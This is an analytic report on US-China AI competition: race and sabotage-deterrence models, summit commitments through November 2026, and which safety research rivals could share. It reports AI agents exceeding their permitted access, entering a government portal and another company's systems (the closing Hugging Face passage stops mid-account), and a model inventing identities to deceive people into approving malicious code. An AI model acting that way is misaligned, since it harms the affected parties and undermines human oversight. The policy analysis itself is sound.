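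A race between two countries could also be riskier than one country racing alone, because each has a reason to cut its safety testing short. If China races, the risk is p₁ when the United States holds back and p₂ when it races too. Holding back is then worth 1 − 10p₁ to the United States and racing is worth 2 − 10p₂, so holding back is the better choice when p₂ − p₁ is more than 0.1.

| Risk if one country races | Extra risk if both race | What pays |
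|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Racing, whatever the other side does |
| Above 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Doing the same as the other side |
| Above 0.1 | Above 0.1 | Holding back, whatever the other side does |
| Below 0.1 | Above 0.1 | Doing the opposite of the other side |

The last row is the game of chicken, in which each country tries to convince the other that it will race no matter what.

Supporters of racing would say that a payoff of 1 is far too high for the country left behind. If it were −5, Washington would need to be 87.5% confident in China at a 20% risk, instead of 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials will reason like this and accept a double-digit risk of losing control because coming second seems unbearable. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

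Anyone who raises the payoff for winning should probably raise p too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

A lead would be worth less if it didn't last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for speed gains very little. Secrecy might not preserve a lead either. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project found that Soviet spies penetrated even its security, and he expects the key ideas in AI to leak just as quickly. But if extra compute speeds up AI research, as Parrack argues, the American lead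 could grow instead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and each can respond to what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and keeping pace with safety research are, and at high risk racing no longer is. Keeping pace together is worth more to both companies than racing forever when

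yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × growth

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, and growth is how fast profits would rise if both raced. If profits would rise by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the threshold is 10% a year. One company may still be tempted to pull ahead alone above that threshold, so it is not enough to make restraint stable. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

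### What makes a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

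If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, a small cut ε in safety has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e.
- Its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, by ε, in the 1 in n cases where it wins.

These effects balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

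| Rivals | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, information about rivals' progress also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety precautions to stay in front.

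Fudenberg and Koh seem to find the opposite, because in their model secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide new abilities for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information only to work out when cutting corners will win. The United States and China can respond to each other for years, so openness between them is more likely to help.

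Safety research can raise the risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety makes countries willing to deploy less mature systems sooner, and the risk this adds can outweigh the safety gains. Stafford and colleagues also find that competition between closely matched rivals is especially dangerous.

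How long a leader could safely pause also depends on how close its rival is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but has less to copy as the gap closes. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that pausing first would not immediately give up the lead, at least while China is so short of chips.

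A pause by one country could still backfire. Gan tests two domestic safety rules that make the leader's AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. This is because the follower keeps racing and can catch up when models are most dangerous. Both countries gain if both pause, but racing remains a stable outcome.

American companies also have reason to hurry because they compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing for commercial leadership. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe at that pace is assumed to be 75%, a figure taken from another scenario. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4%. One laboratory slowing down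 alone achieves much less. If the model is roughly right, American companies would race each other even if China stopped.

People may take less account of the size of the risk than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 participants, in pairs, chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

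In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose Unsafe about as often when the risk of a setback was 60% as when it was 90%. They were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so or when they were falling behind, though the researchers had not planned these two comparisons in advance. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment is a rough guide to how governments would behave. Still, evidence that a rival is holding back may do more to slow a race than another warning about the danger.

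### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could restrain each other without trust. A country that races to build superintelligence threatens everyone else whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so the others have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none will try to build it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the great powers are already in this position.

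The attacks would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker widens the conflict or threatens other targets.

Data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want each side to spell out its escalation steps, build data centres far from cities and allow enough inspection to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary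 chatbot service.

In the example game, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If a sabotaged racer gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4, racing alone stops being the better choice once the chance of sabotage exceeds one in three, even with no risk of disaster.

Critics doubt the threat would be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large project. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless, as do Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who replied to the proposal in 2025. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself, but by then it might be too late.

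Another weakness is that AI development is hard to monitor. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether the AI in a data centre is answering customers or designing its successor, and tests of what an AI can do are unreliable. A false alarm could therefore start the conflict that the threats are meant to prevent. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because a crisis there would put both chip supplies and military forces at risk.

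Boudreaux, in work that Hatz reviews, argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limits. He thinks Washington and Beijing first need to agree on what stability in AI would mean. Deterrence by sabotage may therefore require much of the communication it was meant to replace.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could instead make its lead less frightening by showing that it does not intend to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Those countries would then have less reason to attack. This would also make coming second less bad for China, and so make China more willing to hold back. But it would be hard to make a rival believe a promise that it could not enforce.

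### Is China racing at all?

Several scholars think "race" is the wrong word for what China is doing. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Beijing puts long-term development first while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his stronger claim that American actors "almost entirely constructed" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. They add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that a US government determined to win above all else would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

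American technology companies have promoted the story of an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer. They benefit from it because fear of China helps them argue against regulation. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025 with the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. The companies' claim may still be true, but their interest in it is a good reason to check it against what people in China say and do.

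Chinese state media reject the idea of a race. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports Chinese experts' view that a winner would face the same dangers as everyone else and that the leading powers should cooperate. Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, asks whether those powers can compete without their rivalry leading to domination or permanent confrontation.

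In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest such language yet in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and it may not represent government policy.

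Chinese companies sound more like their American rivals. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. That would reduce the pressure to race, because a company that expects useful AI workers has less to fear from coming second than one that expects a rival to take over the world.

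State media are weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because China has far less compute than the United States and wants Washington to lift its export controls, which talk of a race helps to justify. China's policies are better evidence, and they mainly aim to spread AI through the economy. On balance, Chinese companies are competing hard to build better models, but there is little sign that the government is sprinting to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

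### Which facts would show which game it is?

The risk of disaster is the most important fact and the hardest to establish. Gan uses both 25% and 75%, but these are assumptions. Better evidence would come from whether developers can control more capable models, especially those that can detect when they are being tested. Each government's estimate of the risk matters as much as the true figure. If Washington put the risk at 5% and Beijing put it at 30%, Washington would race, and Beijing would then have to race too unless it thought that joining would greatly increase the danger.

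Developers' behaviour would show whether competition from a second country adds risk. It does if they shorten safety tests or release models early whenever a foreign rival catches up. They may do the same when a domestic rival catches up, and in that case an agreement with China would remove only part of the pressure to rush.

As AI takes over more of the research, the gap between the two countries' models would show whether a lead lasts. If the gap stays at a few months, there is little to gain from racing. If it grows to a year or more, the argument for racing and a rival's reason to consider sabotage both become much stronger.

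A Chinese sprint would be hard to hide completely. China would probably have to put a large share of its scarce chips into one project, and its leading developers might stop publishing their methods and their best models. So far they have kept releasing open-weight models.

Neither country can tell whether to trust the other to match a slowdown while the other has no reason to slow down. To find out, one of them would have to take a limited step that the other could see, such as delaying a particular kind of training, and wait for a response.

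## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold government talks about AI and to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Their presidents have also said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is legally binding, and none limits what either country may build. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had said who would answer the line or what counts as an incident.

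### The first statements, 2023 and 2024

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They promised to work together to understand these risks, but each remained free to write its own rules. Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk directly about AI.

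Those talks had only one session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides published separate summaries and no joint text.

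The talks probably stalled because the two governments wanted different things from them. Washington wanted a technical discussion of risks and had said beforehand that its export controls were not up for negotiation. Beijing saw those controls as a large part of the problem. In August 2024, China's foreign ministry still expected a second round, but none had taken place when Biden left office five months later.

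Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing it (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). That is plausible, although the two sides held no other formal talks on AI risks between Geneva and Lima.

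The sentence covers only the final decision, so both countries remain free to use AI in systems that detect missiles or advise commanders, where an error could mislead the human who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and more detailed controls, and to bring in the other nuclear powers.

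### Beijing, May 2026

Formal talks on AI risks did not resume for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to restart them. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed "to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover.

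The American side was more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda that included a "race to the top" on safety.

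Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July, but they started later. On 21 July Reuters was still reporting the dialogue as a plan, according to Asia Times (2026).

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent used the meetings mainly to arrange the incident channel.

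On the day he met Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he said China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's public remarks only partly support Trump's claim about China. Xi did not ask for limits on AI development, but The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

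After the summit, each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American wording. The AI passages in the two lists differ in only a few places, which suggests that officials negotiated them line by line.

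| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
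| Direct line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", not only what researchers call superintelligence. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference hardly matters while the two sides only exchange views. If they agreed on limits, they would have to define which systems the limits covered, and the different names could let each side interpret the limits differently.

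Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count New York as the first. Neither text mentions the non-state actors that Bessent had emphasised in May. Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda, two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but the AI passages don't mention it either. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closest to Bessent's original aim. He said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

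The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese text lists this separately and does not connect it to AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair for AI, because the Geneva meeting had ended without a date for the next one, while the September texts named the talks, stated their purpose and specified a month.

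### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent set out Washington's aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary of the September agreement mentions neither testing nor human judgment, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

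The presidents met for an hour on 19 November and also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Human control is now a stated aim of both governments, but Xi and Bessent each described it in his own words and neither explained what it would require.

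American accounts of the meeting include two further commitments that Xinhua's does not.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, does not list any guardrails. On the same day, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The phrase is best taken as describing the meeting's mood until one of the governments publishes specific guardrails.

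The other concerns military AI and comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he limited this to "major military actions". Letting a drone pick its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

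If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, the Lima commitment would extend beyond nuclear weapons to conventional war. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with that account but does not mention the armed forces. For now, the Lima statement is firmer because both governments published it.

### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and there seem to have been no later reports of a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may count that meeting as the exchange. But an hour between the presidents, with AI as one of many subjects, would not have been enough time to compare testing methods.

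Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to focus on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for what both now call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and that plan could set dates for the AI talks. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that both sides may prefer to show results first on something easier than AI, such as farm trade.

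### Does any of it bind?

The AI commitments are political statements. The White House has not presented any of them as a treaty, which binds the United States only after two-thirds of the Senate approve it, or as a binding agreement that a president can make without the Senate. A government that broke a commitment would lose only trust and reputation.

The commitments still differ in strength. A sentence that both governments have published is harder to disown than one that a single official reports.

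| Commitment | Date | Who has stated it | Known follow-up by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on understanding the risks of frontier AI | November 2023 | Both, with 26 other countries and the EU | One bilateral session, in Geneva |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both | No public method of checking |
| Hold government talks on AI | May and September 2026 | Both | AI discussed in New York; November exchange unclear |
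| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both | No public staffing or threshold in mid-November |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November 2026 | Press report | No content published |
| Human involvement in major military action | November 2026 | Bessent | No explanation of how it would work |

Making most of these agreements legally binding would add little. A dialogue required by treaty can still fail if one side sends officials with nothing to say, and the incident channel is useful only if officials trust it enough to use it. The commitments on nuclear and military decisions are different, because each country would want to know that the other was keeping them, and neither statement includes a way to check.

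### Why did they return to talks?

Washington's clearest motive was to limit the spread of dangerous AI abilities. Bessent spoke of non-state actors a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at cyberattacks. American export controls cannot stop criminals from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, so the United States needs some Chinese cooperation to keep such abilities from them.

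Public pressure in the United States grew after the May agreement. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", after which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for stricter regulation. The article also reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission in June, and that an Anthropic model was found in August to have invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code. OpenAI said it had no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. These events therefore cannot explain why the talks resumed, but they may help to explain why the September texts added a channel for incidents.

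Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators think the Trump administration asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. But the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before that conference, and American models and compute were well ahead at the time.

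China had its own reasons to cooperate, and Chinese scholars and former officials were calling for cooperation before Trump's visit. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked the two governments to revive their talks on AI. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. An essay in May from CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign-policy think tank, cited Mythos as evidence of how fast the dangers were growing and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is close to the misunderstanding Bessent wants to prevent.

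Talks also give Beijing recognition and a place to object to American controls. The CICIR essay argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules for AI. A *People's Daily* commentary in June opposed an "AI Iron Curtain" and said that competition and cooperation could coexist (South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Chinese officials still spoke well of the dialogue in September, calling it an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

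Concern about safety is probably a real motive on both sides, since the summit could have succeeded without an incident channel. But each side also expects something else from the talks. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, while the *People's Daily* calls for less technological separation. The two sides had much the same disagreement in Geneva.

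### Who runs the talks, and what holds them back?

Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States. China seems to split the work between Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the trade team that met Bessent's in September, and the foreign ministry, which announces and explains the results. Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024. Putting economic officials in charge lets the two sides discuss AI at meetings that both governments want to hold anyway, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips can disrupt the AI talks.

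Trump's cabinet was divided over China policy when he arrived in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026). Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he played this down after the summit, saying all officials were following Trump's instructions. The division matters for AI safety because CAISI, the government's centre for testing models, is part of Lutnick's department. Bessent can offer China an exchange of testing methods, but he needs the Commerce Department's experts to carry it out.

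Bessent's department also helped direct the November rule on remote access to chips. China's negotiators therefore have to discuss shared risks with an official whose policies they consider an attempt to hold their country back. Trump's dislike of regulation limits Bessent too, since he can hardly offer restrictions on American companies that the president refuses to impose.

China's system has different weaknesses. At least three bodies besides the foreign ministry deal with AI: the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. All of them sent officials to Geneva. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of universities and research institutes launched in 2025, so it is not obvious who the American testers' counterparts would be. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept "being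 folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone.

Chinese officials may also be slow to answer calls on an incident channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. In July 2024, Beijing broke off talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. If either government closed an incident channel during a political dispute, it would be unavailable when the two sides were most likely to misread each other.

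## On what can rivals cooperate without giving away an advantage?

The United States and China can probably cooperate on common safety procedures, research into verifying claims about AI, and warnings about AI accidents without giving away much of an advantage. Joint tests of dangerous abilities and shared computers for research are riskier. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 is a good place to start, but they can only use it to share what companies have already told them, and companies may be slow to notice incidents. In July, OpenAI apparently took more than a week to notice that its own agents had broken into another company.

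### Four risks and four kinds of research

Researchers in the two countries already work together on AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They describe four ways in which such work could hurt a country that takes part:

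- It could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate what an AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

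They then rate these risks for four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
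| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a company should take when a model crosses a danger threshold. They are low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main problem is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own interests.

Verification here means checking any claim about an AI system, such as how much compute was used to train it. A rival learns little about building better models from a check, because it confirms what the developer has already said. But inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the tools' code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

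Sharing evaluations, which test what a model can do, can give away an advantage. To find the most a model can do, testers have to use techniques that can also improve its ordinary performance. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons also contain expert knowledge that neither government wants to hand over.

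Rivals could share infrastructure such as a computing cluster for safety research, but a partner could misuse it to build something harmful. Sharing software for running tests is much less risky, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes its own.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements of the risks of cooperating, and don't weigh those risks against the benefits. The researchers also wrote before models such as Mythos could build complete cyberattacks by themselves, a capability that has probably made tests of cyber abilities more sensitive.

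Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the AI dialogue to compare how the two countries test models before release, but sharing tests can give away an advantage. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the talks cover cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the subjects where tests reveal the most. The two sides could avoid this problem by exchanging procedures while keeping their test questions and their methods for drawing out a model's abilities secret. They could discuss when a developer should test, how to keep the answers out of the training data, and what result should delay a release.

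Cooperation does not extend to access to the models themselves. Anthropic's programme for using its Mythos model to defend software grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

### Can safety methods be shared like nuclear locks?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries gained if neither had an accident, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

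Some AI safety tools resemble these locks, which do not make a bomb more powerful. For example, a program that monitors AI agents and stops them when they leave their assigned network does not make the agents cleverer. Training methods fit the comparison less well, because a model that reliably does what its user wants is also a better product.

The American government controlled its nuclear weapons and could decide what to tell Moscow about them, whereas companies develop most AI safety methods. OpenAI or Anthropic might not want to help Moonshot even if Washington approved.

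### What would an incident channel do?

A common definition of an AI incident counts as a protocol, so it falls in the area with the lowest risk. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has designed a mechanism around one. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose permanent talks with four functions:

1. The two sides agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
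2. They routinely exchange information about risks, past incidents and their own rules.
3. They set up procedures for notifying each other when an incident happens.
4. They consult afterwards and review what went wrong.

The model for cooperation is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such talks that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

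*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, another IAPS proposal, by Elmgren and Koh, covers the notification step in more detail. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse would not count. The channel would cover accidents, loss of control, misuse by criminals and theft by third parties. Notices would be voluntary and would contain technical facts, while accusations against the other government would go through other channels.

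Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could answer on the American side, with technical support from the model testers at CAISI. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar centre for nuclear risks. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could answer, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models. Elmgren and Koh want civilians in charge because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. The existing military line between the two countries also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

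The governments have not adopted this arrangement. Bessent's Treasury leads the American side of the talks but lacks the State Department's experience running such a line.

### How can a government tell an accident from an attack?

Suppose an AI system breaks into Chinese networks from American servers, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington then sends a message saying that it was an accident. How much that should reassure Beijing depends on how often Washington would send the message in each case:

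odds of an attack after the message = odds before × (chance of the message after an attack ÷ chance of the message after an accident)

If Washington would report 80% of real accidents, and would send the same message to disguise 20% of real attacks, the message lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 20%. If it would send the message equally often in both cases, the estimate stays at 50%.

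On the same figures, Beijing should raise its estimate to 80% if it hears nothing from Washington, because silence is also evidence. A channel that usually works therefore makes silence more alarming, which is dangerous if Washington is silent only because the company responsible has not noticed.

Before it knows the cause of an incident, a government could help by sending a short notice that it is investigating. It could later share details that an attacker would not want to give away, such as the network addresses involved and a way to stop the agents. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the two sides could set these up without trusting each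 other first.

An incident channel would help less with errors inside one country's own armed forces. According to CNN's military sources, as relayed in TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, the US military nearly intercepted a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of something an AI system had made up. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry paid little attention because it was busy with imaginary disasters. Washington could not have warned Beijing about an error it had not yet found, but it could have asked about the ship. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing military communication lines for cases like this.

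### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software bugs into working attacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of code packages. OpenAI (2026) gave this account of what they did:

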